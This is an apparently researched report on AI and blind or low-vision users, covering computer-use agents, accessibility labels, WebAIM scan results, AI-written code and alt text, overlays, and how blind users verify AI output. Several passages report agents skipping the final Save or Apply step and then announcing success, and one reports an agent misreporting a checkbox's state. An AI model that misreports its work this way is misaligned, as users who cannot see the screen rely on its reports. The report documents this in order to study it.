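In interviews, several participants said they didn't always want the agent to do the whole task. They wanted it to explain an unfamiliar screen, help when they got stuck, or teach them the steps. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an assistant designed for this, which gives screen reader users step-by-step instructions instead of acting for them. Participants in the diary study who did want to delegate still wanted control over actions that are hard to reverse. One said of the agent, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

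### Agents that work by keyboard or with a magnifier

Most agents click with a mouse, while screen reader users work from the keyboard, which makes it harder for them to follow the agent or take over halfway through a task. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could work more like blind and low-vision (BLV) people. The researchers recorded eight BLV people and eight sighted people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows, then gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

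| Who did the tasks | Success | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | about 85% | 211 seconds |
| Agent with mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Agent with keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Agent with the screen magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

The drop from 78% to 42% shows how much the agent relied on the mouse, but it is weaker evidence about screen reader use. NVDA was running during the keyboard test, but the agent still received screenshots of the whole desktop and couldn't use the speech that a blind person would rely on. The agent often lost track of which window would receive its keystrokes and kept typing into the wrong one after a dialog had opened.

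Under magnification, the control that the agent needed was often just outside the enlarged area, and the agent failed to work out which way to move. Its exact success rate is uncertain because the reported 28.3% corresponds to 17 tasks, but only two successes are described in another passage of the paper. Qwen3-VL, a freely available model from Alibaba, failed every task with the magnifier on. It clicked in the wrong places because it chose positions as if it were looking at the full screen. Low-vision users may therefore get worse results if they leave their magnifier on and the agent receives the enlarged view.

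In all three conditions, the agent often did everything except the last step. It would change a setting without pressing "Apply", or prepare a PDF without pressing "Save", as GPT-5 did in the diary study. The blind and low-vision participants, by contrast, listened for confirmations such as "Saved" or "Added to cart", and sometimes repeated an action to make sure it had worked. This slowed them down but prevented premature actions. When an agent skips the last step and then announces success, these users don't get the confirmation they normally wait for.

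### Missing and misleading labels

An agent that reads the accessibility tree depends on the same labels as a screen reader. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a page of advice for website owners, says that the agent in Atlas uses ARIA, attributes that developers add to a page's code to supply names, roles and states. So if a button has no name, both the blind user and the agent may not be able to tell what it does.

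Such gaps are common in the material that researchers use to train and test agents. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of phone screens with recordings of people doing tasks. Of the elements counted as needing a description, 57% had one. For text fields, checkboxes and other input controls, the figure was only 27%, or 31% if the hint text inside a field counts as its name. True coverage is somewhat higher, because the count includes decorative images that need no description.

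Tests based on this collection may also overstate how well agents perform. The people in the recordings tapped well-labelled icons more often than the other icons on the same screens, so an agent tested on those taps gets easier targets than it would in the rest of the app.

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), which describes software for detecting navigation problems, lists a checkbox that is ticked while its ARIA state is "unchecked". Suppose the box gives consent to marketing emails, and a blind user asks an agent to make sure it is off. An agent that relies on the accessibility tree will leave the box alone and report that it is off. If the user then checks with a screen reader that receives the same false state, they will hear "not checked" even though they have consented to the emails. An agent that compared the tree with a screenshot could detect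 the tick.

The order of the accessibility tree can also mislead an agent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) reports that a grid of products on Amazon appears in the tree underneath a legal disclaimer, because the page's code moves it there. Content marked aria-hidden, such as the formulas in Gemini, is missing from the tree. The researchers still preferred the tree for their own agent because it covers desktop programs as well as websites. These examples show that the errors exist, but not how often they cause an agent to do the wrong thing.

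Website owners now have a commercial reason to write more labels, which could help blind users. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, expects some owners to fill them with advertising terms to attract agents, as they have long done with alt text to attract search engines. A screen reader would then speak the advertising instead of a button's real name. Roselli reports having already seen labels stuffed with keywords. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, thinks the effect on accessibility could be good or bad, and notes that a proposed W3C group on web agents plans to coordinate with the existing accessibility groups.

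### What agents save

Blind people have good reasons to use agents despite these errors. In the Morae interviews, the four participants tried tasks both with the agent and with a screen reader alone. They completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217. The interviews covered 24 tasks, so the difference in success is about four tasks. The low success rate without the agent also shows how badly some websites work with a screen reader.

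In the Windows recordings, by contrast, the mouse-and-keyboard agent was slower and less successful than the blind and low-vision participants. The two studies used different agents and tasks. The Windows tasks could mostly be done with a screen reader, while the interview tasks came from applications that participants had already wanted help with. An agent probably helps most when a website is hard to use by ear, and least in a program the user knows well.

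A larger experiment also found a benefit. Its 30 blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with a conversational browsing system than with traditional screen readers, according to *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026). The system was a research prototype, so commercial agents may not do as well on ordinary websites.

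The time an agent takes also differs from the time its user spends. A user who trusts the agent can do something else during a five-minute task, but one who has to follow each step and then inspect the result may save little or no time. The 42 seconds don't include the time spent checking.

### Newer agents

Companies have since replaced the models in these studies with more capable ones, so the success rates are out of date. Current agents probably find Word's custom margins and press Save more reliably. But greater capability won't by itself tell them a user's unstated preferences, correct a website's false labels, or let a screen reader user follow what the agents are doing.

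Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash appears to be the newest model with published results on this kind of use. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) tested it on NeXUI, a benchmark that requires an agent to explain each step as well as complete the task. An explanation loses marks if it describes a change that hasn't happened yet. Some tasks also require the agent to stop for approval. In one, it must fill in a payment to a contact, then hand control back before pressing the final button.

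Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 11 of the 25 tasks (44%), only one more than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (40%). The test probably understates what current agents can do, because the models received text without screenshots and NeXUI accepts only one route through each task. Patapati didn't include blind users in the test, so the scores don't measure whether a listener would have found the explanations useful or noticed when one was wrong.

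## Does AI make web pages easier or harder to read with a screen reader?

AI agents and screen readers depend on the same names, roles and states in a page's code, and AI now writes a growing share of that code. AI also writes alt text, powers scripts marketed as repairing websites, and tests pages for accessibility. The best-known measure of whether pages are improving is the WebAIM Million, an annual scan of the home pages of a million leading websites. It showed five years of slow progress, then a reversal in 2026.

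### What the scan found

WAVE, WebAIM's checking software, loads each home page, runs its scripts and checks the result. It can detect a button with no name, an image with no alt attribute, or text too pale for its background, but it can't tell whether a button's name is correct or alt text matches the picture. Popular automated tools each detect less than half of accessibility errors, according to HTTP Archive (2025), which runs a similar survey. As WebAIM (2025) points out, a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible, so the true failure rate is higher than the published one.

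| Average home page, February scan | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pages with a detected WCAG failure | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Errors per page | 56.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Elements per page | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) confirms the rise in errors per page. The other 2026 figures come from Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), which summarizes WebAIM's report.

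The reversal cancelled one year of progress, returning the share of failing pages to its 2024 level, still below the 98.1% of 2020. Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, overstates the loss as six years of progress. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, thinks a statistician would probably call the change normal variation. Sampling error is tiny with a million pages, but the list of websites changes each year, and the rise only matches the unusually large fall of the year before.

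The types of error matter more to screen reader users than the total.

| Error | Pages affected in 2025 | Pages affected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Images without alt text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form fields without labels | 48.2% | 51.0% |
| Empty links | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Empty buttons | 29.6% | 30.6% |

Low contrast increased most. It makes text harder to read for people with low vision but doesn't affect speech or braille output. Errors that affect screen readers changed less. For people who listen to pages, forms and buttons got slightly worse, and images got slightly better because fewer lacked alt text.

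### Did AI-written code cause the reversal?

Gullo reports that many accessibility practitioners blame "vibe coding", where someone describes a website in ordinary language and publishes what the AI builds. According to Agiledrop, WebAIM's report also pointed to third-party code and to "automated or AI-assisted coding practices". But the scan doesn't record who or what wrote a page, so it can't test this explanation directly. WebAIM's later article doesn't mention AI and attributes persistent barriers to organisations' priorities.

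The timing only weakly supports the claim. Errors per page had already risen by 13.6% in the year to February 2024 (WebAIM, 2024), then fell by 10.3% the following year. Programmers were using AI throughout. If AI-written code caused the rise in 2026, some other factor must have outweighed it in 2025.

Page size is another possible cause. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of elements on the average page grew by 14% and the number of errors by 10%, so errors per element fell slightly. (Agiledrop reports 22.5% growth in elements in one year, but that matches the increase since 2024.) AI may itself have made pages bigger by making code easier to produce. WebAIM warns against judging pages by errors per element, because developers can lower that figure by adding containers that do nothing.

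The average number of ARIA attributes per page also rose, from 106 to 133. Pages with ARIA averaged 59 errors in 2026, compared with 42 on pages without it. Complex pages tend to have more ARIA and more errors, so the difference doesn't show that ARIA caused the errors. In 2025, ARIA use grew by 18.5% while errors fell.

A better test is to examine pages that AI is known to have written. For its AIMAC benchmark, the GAAD Foundation, an accessibility organisation, had 37 models build 28 kinds of page from prompts that didn't mention accessibility. In the January 2026 results, the models averaged 385 violations each, or about 14 per page. Home pages on the web averaged 51 errors in 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable, because AIMAC used a different checker and its pages lacked the advertising and outside scripts of a commercial website. Still, the AIMAC results give no reason to think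 that AI writes less accessible pages than people do. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found AI-generated code slightly more accessible than human code.

The mix of errors in AIMAC's pages does fit the claim. Low contrast made up 83% of the violations, and missing alt text wasn't among the six most common. If more home pages came from AI, low contrast should become more common and missing alt text less so, as happened in 2026. But form labels also got worse in the scan, even though they were a small part of AIMAC's total. Low contrast was also already the most common error on the web. AI may have contributed to the reversal, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause.

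AI could also do harm that the scan would miss. The WebAIM Million covers a fixed number of home pages, so it doesn't count the extra pages that AI lets people publish. Groves (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Development*, asks whether a team that doubles its output with AI has also doubled its capacity to check for accessibility. Groves also describes a developer approving a faulty control that an AI agent wrote, which then becomes the pattern for the whole application, so every later feature has the same fault.

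### What coding agents leave out

Huq and colleagues had AI coding agents build 90 websites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. They used three agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The prompts described what each website should do but didn't ask for accessibility. They then ran three automated accessibility checkers at several points during a visit to each site, because some errors appear only after a user opens a menu or fills in a form.

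All 90 websites had low-contrast violations, and 58 had elements whose name, role or value was missing or wrong. Form fields lacked reliable names or labels in 27 of the 30 meal planners. In one course catalogue, the button showing the company's name and slogan had the hidden name "Go to course catalog", so a screen reader would read that out instead of the words on the screen.

The agents had tested only whether their websites worked. Eighty of the 90 websites passed every functional test. In about half of the runs with readable reasoning, the agent mentioned accessibility, but no agent ran an accessibility check.

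Three blind testers tried one website of each type, chosen from those with the best automated scores.

| Website | Elements the checkers flagged | Problems each blind tester reported |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2 and 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7 and 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2 and 3 |

The travel journal had the most flagged elements but gave the testers the least trouble. The meal planner was probably harder because it had a long form. Three testers and three websites are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show that a count of violations can be a poor predictor of a screen reader user's experience.

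KESQ's *Study* (2026) describes a test in which AudioEye asked five AI coding tools to build websites that met WCAG. The tools did not meet basic standards. AudioEye sells accessibility products, so it has a commercial interest in that result, but the result is consistent with Huq and colleagues' work.

### Alt text written by AI

Website owners and social media platforms can now generate alt text automatically. The results are often accurate but useless, as in this example from the American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025): "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass." A model that receives only the picture has no information about why the picture is on the page. The same photograph might show a missing dog on one website and advertise a park on another, and a listener needs different facts in each case.

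The problem is worse when the image is a link. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, 44% of the images without alt text were links. A shop might use a photograph of a boot as its link to the winter sale. "Brown leather boot on a white background" describes the picture correctly, but the listener needs to know that the link leads to the sale.

In *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, tried versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude on pictures from a science textbook, without the surrounding text. One picture's published alt text describes a light-colored toad covered in bright green spots. Given a detailed prompt with an example, Gemini produced "A green toad sits on a concrete surface", which adds the concrete and leaves out the spots. Simpler prompts produced whole paragraphs. One placed the light on the toad's left and another on its right,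 so at least one was wrong.

All three services made mistakes, such as placing a plant in a garden that the picture didn't show. Asking the same service again mostly produced the same description in slightly different words. The consortium concluded that people must check AI descriptions before publishing them. It calls the test a snapshot and gives no error rates. Companies have since released better models, but even a more accurate model can't identify a picture's purpose unless the website supplies the surrounding text.

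An automated checker can't detect a false description. It looks for an alt attribute and may flag suspicious contents, such as a file name or the word "image". The American Foundation for the Blind gives the hypothetical example of a caption that describes people smiling at a party when the picture shows three people in suits at a funeral. A page with that caption passes the check and the listener has no reason to doubt the description, whereas if the caption were missing, the page would fail and the listener would know that a description was missing. Part of the fall in missing alt text in 2026 could therefore come from descriptions that nobody has checked, though the scan can't show how many there are.

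### Overlays

An overlay is a script that a website's owner adds to fix accessibility problems automatically. It runs in the visitor's browser after the page arrives and changes the browser's copy of it, for example by adding alt text, labels or ARIA. Many overlays also display a menu for changing colours or text size, settings that browsers and operating systems already offer. The website's own code doesn't change, so the fixes are missing if the script doesn't load.

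The script has to guess what each unlabelled element is for. If it labels a map's zoom button "Search" because the icon is a magnifying glass, the screen reader will say "Search" where it used to say only "Button". Even accessiBe, which sells overlays, acknowledges in *The web got harder to navigate this year* that with badly written ARIA, a screen reader "announces the wrong thing, creates navigation loops, and skips content entirely".

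Some blind users prefer to do without overlays. *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (Roselli, 2025) reports that people have made tools and guides for blocking accessiBe's product. This shows that it gets in some people's way, but not how many. According to Gullo, a settlement between LightHouse, an organisation for blind people in San Francisco, and the payroll company ADP states that overlays "will not suffice to achieve Accessibility".

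In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle allegations about its AI-powered overlay, accessWidget. The company had claimed that the product could make any website comply with WCAG. One advertisement, which the law firm Fredrikson quotes from the FTC's complaint, promised compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year. According to the complaint, the product failed in a number of instances to make menus, headings, tables and images accessible.

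The FTC also alleged that accessiBe formatted third-party articles and reviews to look like independent opinions and did not disclose its connections to the reviewers. The final order, which the FTC approved in April 2025, prohibits misleading claims. It lasts 20 years and requires annual compliance reports, according to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*.

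Because accessiBe settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The order limits what the company can claim without evidence, but it doesn't ban accessWidget or find that every automated repair fails. accessiBe now argues for combining automation with manual testing by specialists who use assistive technology themselves.

### AI agents as testers

An AI agent can try to use a web page through a screen reader instead of scanning the page's code. A website's owner might ask an agent to buy a ticket with the screen reader NVDA and treat a completed purchase as proof that the site is accessible. Steenhout (2026) argues in *AI can operate a screen reader. What does that actually test?* that a completed purchase shows only that one agent completed one route with one setup.

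The setup determines what information the agent gets. Some tools run a real screen reader and record its speech as text, while others only estimate that speech. An agent may also have direct access to the page's structure, which lets it find the purchase button without listening for it. Testing with an agent that works from screenshots, as Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' did, reveals little about what a screen reader would say, even if the agent completes every task.

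When an AI agent completes a task by keyboard, this rules out some faults on the route it took, such as a control that the agent couldn't reach. An agent can also detect missing accessible names, or keyboard focus that jumps to the wrong place. A conventional scan of a single page may miss some of these faults.

The agent is given its goal at the start and receives each announcement as text. It doesn't have to keep up with speech, remember its place while a voice keeps talking, or work out whether an interruption mattered. A person booking a flight has to discover which controls exist, check that the dates registered, and find their place again after missing an announcement. An agent could therefore pass a form that takes a blind customer half an hour. It could also fail a good form because it overlooked an ordinary screen reader command, and it may take a different route the next time.

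Steenhout recommends using agents to find problems for an expert to investigate, then adding a fixed test for each real fault so that it can't return unnoticed. Magnification and voice control need separate tests. Studies with disabled users are also necessary to learn how much effort a website takes to use.

### Repairs and home-made tools

AI can improve a page that would otherwise get no accessibility work. In 2025 the average home page had 11 images without alt text, and the American Foundation for the Blind accepts that a vague description is sometimes better than none. Gorla (2026), in *Accessibility in the age of AI*, notes that designers, programmers and testers can now use AI to check accessibility in their daily work.

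To measure the effect of this kind of help, Huq and colleagues had a coding agent rebuild 24 of their websites with a "skill", a file of instructions the agent can consult while it works. One of the two skills covered accessibility in general, and the other included scripts for checking contrast.

| Average result for the 24 websites | No skill | General skill | Contrast skill |
|---|---|---|---|
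| Accessibility score out of 100 | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with low contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |

Both skills reduced violations, but no website became fully accessible, and the general skill broke many functions that had worked before. The blind testers reported 38 problems on three of the original websites and 32 on the versions built using the general skill. The agents also introduced new faults by adding hidden labels that didn't match the words on the screen, which can stop a person who controls the computer by voice from activating a button by its visible name.

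Intopia (2026), a benchmark updated in December, also found that every model in its latest test improved when it used an accessibility skill. Intopia wrote that skill itself and has so far tested only simple components, not whole pages. *AccessGuru* (2025) used language models to find and fix accessibility violations in existing pages. The errors it most often left unfixed included low contrast and a missing main heading, which many screen reader users look for first. According to a review, *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), most research on such repairs covers narrow tasks and lacks shared benchmarks, so it's hard to know which method works best.

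Blind people are also using AI to repair software themselves. AccessWorld's *DIY Accessibility* (2026) describes how an author with essentially no coding knowledge tried this, inspired by a session at the American Council of the Blind's convention. On Double Tap's *Vibe Coding with AI*, the podcaster Steven Scott explains how he used AI to build an NVDA add-on and a script that made an audio program easier to use with VoiceOver. A contributor to AppleVis' *Can we talk about vibe coding?* needed Bitbucket, a website for managing code, for work, but an update had made part of it almost impossible to use with VoiceOver. The contributor turned to ChatGPT after struggling with it for about eight months.

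A screen-reader user who asks AI to name an unlabelled button can hear whether it now has a name, and can press it to find out whether the name is right. They may not be able to tell whether the AI's code is secure or has broken something else. The repair also helps only the people who install it, and the website's next update may undo it.

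## How do blind users check AI output, and what does it cost them?

Most AI answers are harder to test than the name of a button. To check whether a tin holds beans or a chart shows the right numbers, blind users combine what they already know with touch, other apps and help from other people. The verification burden is the time, effort and money this takes, along with the loss of privacy and the dependence on others.

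*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic account of how blind people check AI output. In September and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States who regularly used AI apps for visual help. Twenty-five were blind, about half of them with some perception of light, and one had low vision. All of them used Seeing AI, but only seven had tried Be My AI, which was then new. Before the interviews, the researchers asked each person to send examples of output they trusted, distrusted and were unsure about.

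### Knowledge and context

The quickest check is to ask whether an answer makes sense. Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study knew that text recognition often turns "m" into "rn", so one who heard a web address ending in "dot corn" understood "dot com". Another had never heard of a snack called Heetos and concluded that it was Cheetos. A third used Be My AI in a familiar bar and rejected the description because it listed brands that the bar didn't sell.

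This check takes almost no effort, but it misses errors that sound plausible. One participant used Seeing AI to read work paperwork containing the date "10/01". The app announced a deadline of October 1st, which sounded plausible, but the correct date was January 10th.

When the answer comes from a document, the user can go back to the source. *Beyond Alternative Text*, a paper from November 2026, describes a prototype that answers questions about scientific documents and keeps the original PDF and the prepared descriptions available. But the paper also notes that nobody has yet tested whether blind readers can use these records to check an answer. The original PDF may be hard to navigate, or its text layer may be wrong.

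### Touch, sound and smell

Blind users can check some physical objects without a camera, by touching or shaking them. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants could often tell beans from corn or tomatoes by shaking the can. When an app described a package as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, another participant felt the cellophane and recognised a three-pack of corn on the cob. A third rejected the description "light blue" for a dress shirt because the material felt like that of the lavender one.

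Blind users can check by touch whether AI has identified the right kind of object. They can't use touch to check details that are only printed, such as a flavour, dose or expiry date, or to check objects out of reach. Smell can help them tell oregano from dill once the jars are open, but not two strengths of the same tablet.

### Trying it out

Users can test some answers by acting on them. A school employee asked Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, planning to give it to family for emergencies, and then called the number. The call reached the school counsellor's line, which showed that the number was wrong. This check was reliable because it didn't depend on the AI's reading of the photo.

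Testing instructions takes longer. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports interviews with 14 blind screen reader users about getting technical support from AI. The users described carrying out each step, listening to the screen reader's response and retracing their steps to make sure nothing else had changed. One participant tried the AI's steps for fixing a JAWS setting two or three times, thinking they had missed something, before deciding the steps were wrong. A failed attempt doesn't by itself show whether the instructions or the user was at fault, and trial and error is an unsafe way to check something like a medicine dose.

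### A second photo, and who gets the blame

For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who mainly used screen readers. One participant usually takes three or four photos of an object from different angles and believes the AI's answer if, for example, "bottle" comes up three times.

A new photo can catch an error caused by blur or bad framing in the first one. But if a user takes three photos, the errors aren't independent, because the photos show the same label in the same light, and the same model may favour the same popular brand each time. If the errors were independent, a model that misidentifies one flawed photo in four, roughly GPT-4.1's rate in Garg and colleagues' product test, would misidentify all three only 1 time in 64. Three matching answers are therefore weaker evidence than that figure suggests, while a disagreement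 shows that at least one answer is wrong.

People who retake photos often assume that they caused the problem. Sakib and colleagues call this self-blame bias. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one of their participants said, listing poor lighting and the wrong distance. Alharbi and colleagues had heard similar doubts in 2023, including from someone who wondered whether their own picture-taking had caused the inaccuracy.

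Users who blame their own photos are partly right, since Garg and colleagues' models did much worse on flawed photos than on clear ones. But while a bad photo explains why a model couldn't read a label, it doesn't explain why the model named a product anyway instead of abstaining. Someone who blames their own aim may keep adjusting the phone when they should doubt the app. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

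Alharbi and colleagues explain the problem using an idea from the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson. A wheelchair user "misfits" a building that has only stairs, but would "fit" if it had a lift. The misfit is between the person and the building, not a defect in the person. Similarly, computer vision works less well with blind people's photos because developers have trained it mostly on photos taken by sighted people.

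Some users also misfit because of their language or culture. One participant owned a T-shirt showing an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian culture, wearing a crown. Seeing AI described the figure as an animal, and the participant rejected this because none of their shirts had an animal on it. Alharbi and colleagues see such checks as expertise that people develop by living with misfits, but they also ask whether blind people should have to do this work.

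### Barcodes

One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study scans a can's barcode before asking an AI to describe the can. If the scan identifies the can as beans, the AI's description should too. The scan is a more independent check than another photo because the app looks up the barcode number in a product database instead of interpreting the picture on the label.

Scanning a barcode can confirm a product's brand and variety if the product is in the database, but an ordinary barcode doesn't include the expiry date or show whether the package is damaged. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants described buying a soda or similar product at a small Mexican shop and spending about six minutes looking for the barcode. When the participant scanned it, Seeing AI couldn't recognise the product.

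### Asking again, or asking another AI

A user can also question the model's answer, but the model may be wrong whether it changes that answer or keeps it. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants gave the example of asking whether a shirt was really red and being told that it was actually maroon. The model may have corrected a mistake, or it may have changed its answer only because the question expressed doubt. In another case, Be My AI described a participant's white cane as a hiking pole and kept that answer when the owner asked which it was.

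Blind users can check an AI description by using a second tool on the same scene. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room with TapTapSee and Seeing AI, and one app identified an object as a clock while the other identified it as a hat. The mismatch was a useful warning, but the participant still didn't know whether the object was either one. Another participant wanted to check the order of the buttons on a grill, but Seeing AI couldn't help because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

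Agreement between tools can also mislead, since different models may make the same mistake. A tool that works differently is a better check. One student used Seeing AI to skim letters from college and also put them through a portable scanner, which doesn't need to be aimed like a phone.

### Trial on familiar objects

Many people test an app on things they already know before relying on it for anything else. Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study recommended this to new users, and one warned against testing on anything where a wrong answer could do harm.

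*Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 blind screen reader users and records of how a blind member of the research team used AI. He asked Be My AI about a radiator's control panel, switched its buttons on and off, and asked again to find out whether the app would detect the change. He learned that some of the details were wrong only later, when he checked with his partner. The app had described the power button as green when it wasn't lit. He called this a turning point in how much he trusted the results.

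His test worked only because a sighted person could check the answers. Users can learn from trials like this what kinds of mistakes an app tends to make, but an app that gets one object right may still get the next one wrong. What they learn can also go out of date. One woman interviewed by Tang and colleagues had experimented at length with her prompts, but felt that the models were changing almost daily.

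### A sighted person

A sighted person can compare a description with the scene directly. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants took a photo in the staff room of the school where they worked, and Be My AI described a vending machine. This surprised the participant, because other schools' staff rooms hadn't had one, but a colleague who came in confirmed that it was there. Background knowledge alone would have led the participant to reject a correct description. Another participant occasionally asks the driver of an accessible transport service whether an app got the colour of a shirt right.

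Sighted helpers also make mistakes. One of Tang and colleagues' participants recounted an online post about an image that AI had described as a person's hands on a braille book. An interpreter from Aira agreed, but when the post's writer shared it with a group, the description turned out to be misleading. The "book" looked more like a sheet of candy buttons, small sweets stuck to paper in rows. Hearing the AI's answer first may make a helper more likely to accept it, so it's safer to ask "What is this?" before mentioning that answer.

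Tang and colleagues found that people treated information from both humans and AI as tentative, an attitude the researchers call "everyday uncertainty". Several participants used ChatGPT or Gemini to outline a document, expecting some errors, and then used the outline to decide what to read. Another asked Gemini about US national strategy and found that about half of its links were wrong or dead, but used its keywords for a web search. These users mostly checked answers by correcting them gradually, rather than by testing them at the end.

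### How many errors do people notice?

In interviews, blind users can describe how they check AI output, but they can't report errors they never found. Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured these missed errors directly in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*. They sent 15 grocery products and an iPhone running an object recognition app to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. The products included pairs that feel alike, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke.

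The participants heard the list of products in advance. They then picked up each one, photographed it, heard the app's label and judged whether it was right. If the app returned "Don't know", they took another photo. They went through all 15 products twice, in a different order the second time. The table shows the average number of judgments per person.

| | Accepted the label | Rejected the label |
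|---|---|---|
| The label was right | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| The label was wrong | 3.7 | 3.2 |

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors. They rejected very few correct labels, so they weren't simply guessing. About 77% of all labels were correct, compared with about 86% of the labels participants accepted. Checking therefore helped, but about one in seven accepted labels was still wrong.

Participants felt certain or very certain about 90% of the correct labels they accepted and about 84% of the wrong ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Afterwards, eight of the 12 didn't consider errors hard to identify. With practice, their average decision time fell from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds, but they caught no more errors the second time. They also became less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different label. One participant noticed a mistake only when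 the app identified two different cans of LaCroix, a sparkling water, as apricot.

The app was much simpler than a current AI model and got about a quarter of its labels wrong. Knowing the 15 possible answers probably made the task easier than identifying an unknown package, while the pairs of similar products made it harder. The participants also knew they were supposed to find errors, but people using an app at home may not be thinking about errors.

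Later interview studies, including those by Tang and colleagues and Sakib and colleagues, describe how people check AI output but don't count the errors they miss. Peng and colleagues' few follow-up interviews suggest that users rarely notice when a web agent makes a choice for them. The closest later measurement of what people miss while actively checking AI output comes from work with spreadsheets.

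### Spreadsheets: correct numbers and missing charts

In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) watched 12 screen reader users, 11 totally blind and one legally blind, check AI's work on spreadsheets. A screen reader reads a spreadsheet cell by cell, which makes it hard to take in, so these users have a strong reason to use AI. But a single wrong formula can cause errors throughout a column.

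Each participant worked on one of two files during a session of about two hours. The first contained World Bank inflation figures for 162 countries from 2013 to 2023, up to 1,782 figures in all, and participants asked AI to extract information, analyse trends and create charts. The second was a marksheet for 100 students, and participants used AI to write formulas, change the sheet's appearance and add conditional formatting, which colours cells according to a rule, such as red for marks below 50.

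They used their own screen readers, JAWS or NVDA, and the AI tools they preferred. ChatGPT was the most common, followed by Copilot and Gemini. Everyone checked the output, in some combination of five ways:

- They inspected the spreadsheet themselves, using the screen reader and Excel's sorting, searching and filtering commands.
- They questioned the same AI further, asked for its code or reasoning, or started a new chat so that its earlier answer wouldn't influence the next one.
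- They gave the output to a different AI tool, as nine of the 12 did. For visual work these included Picture Smart, Be My AI and Seeing AI.
- They turned to sighted people, or explained that they would. All but one would have wanted this help for visual tasks.
- They compared the result with what they already knew about the data.

Excel's own commands are good for checking numbers. If an AI names the country with the highest inflation in 2022, the user can sort the 2022 inflation column and read the top row. They can read a formula in its cell and test it on a student whose marks are easy to add up. They can also filter a column by colour to list the red cells and check whether each mark is below 50.

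A blind user can check the numbers behind a chart by ear, but has to depend on a description to learn whether the legend appears twice or an edge is cut off. If the tool that writes the description receives only a screenshot, it can't detect faults outside the visible part of the spreadsheet.

The errors followed this division, with 15 of the 18 that the researchers observed occurring in visual tasks. Some charts were missing or cut off, and others plotted the wrong data or duplicated the legend. Conditional formatting was missing or had the wrong colours, and some columns were too wide. Participants missed about half of these visual errors, even though everyone had checked.

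Several of the checks gave participants false confidence. Different models, or new chats with the same model, sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Participants also tended to trust tools that were easy to use with a screen reader or had a good reputation, and one admitted agreeing with a tool when its data was wrong. Ten of the 12 became more confident when they read the AI's step-by-step reasoning. But the controls for opening it were hard to find by ear, and a convincing account of how to make a chart doesn't show that the chart appeared.

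Perera and colleagues' participants missed about the same share of errors as Hong and Kacorri's, but each study had 12 people and the tasks were very different, so this could be a coincidence. Both groups knew researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. But people at work can take more time and ask a colleague before sending a chart.

### What checking costs

The most obvious burden is time. Hong and Kacorri's participants needed a few seconds to judge a label, while the search for a barcode took about six minutes. Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* said that checking instructions can turn a task that takes a sighted person seconds into one that takes minutes or longer. One man interviewed by Tang and colleagues uses ChatGPT's summaries to find his way through articles, but he always reads the article as well because he doesn't fully believe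 the summary. These are single episodes and laboratory timings, so they don't show how much time checking takes in an ordinary week.

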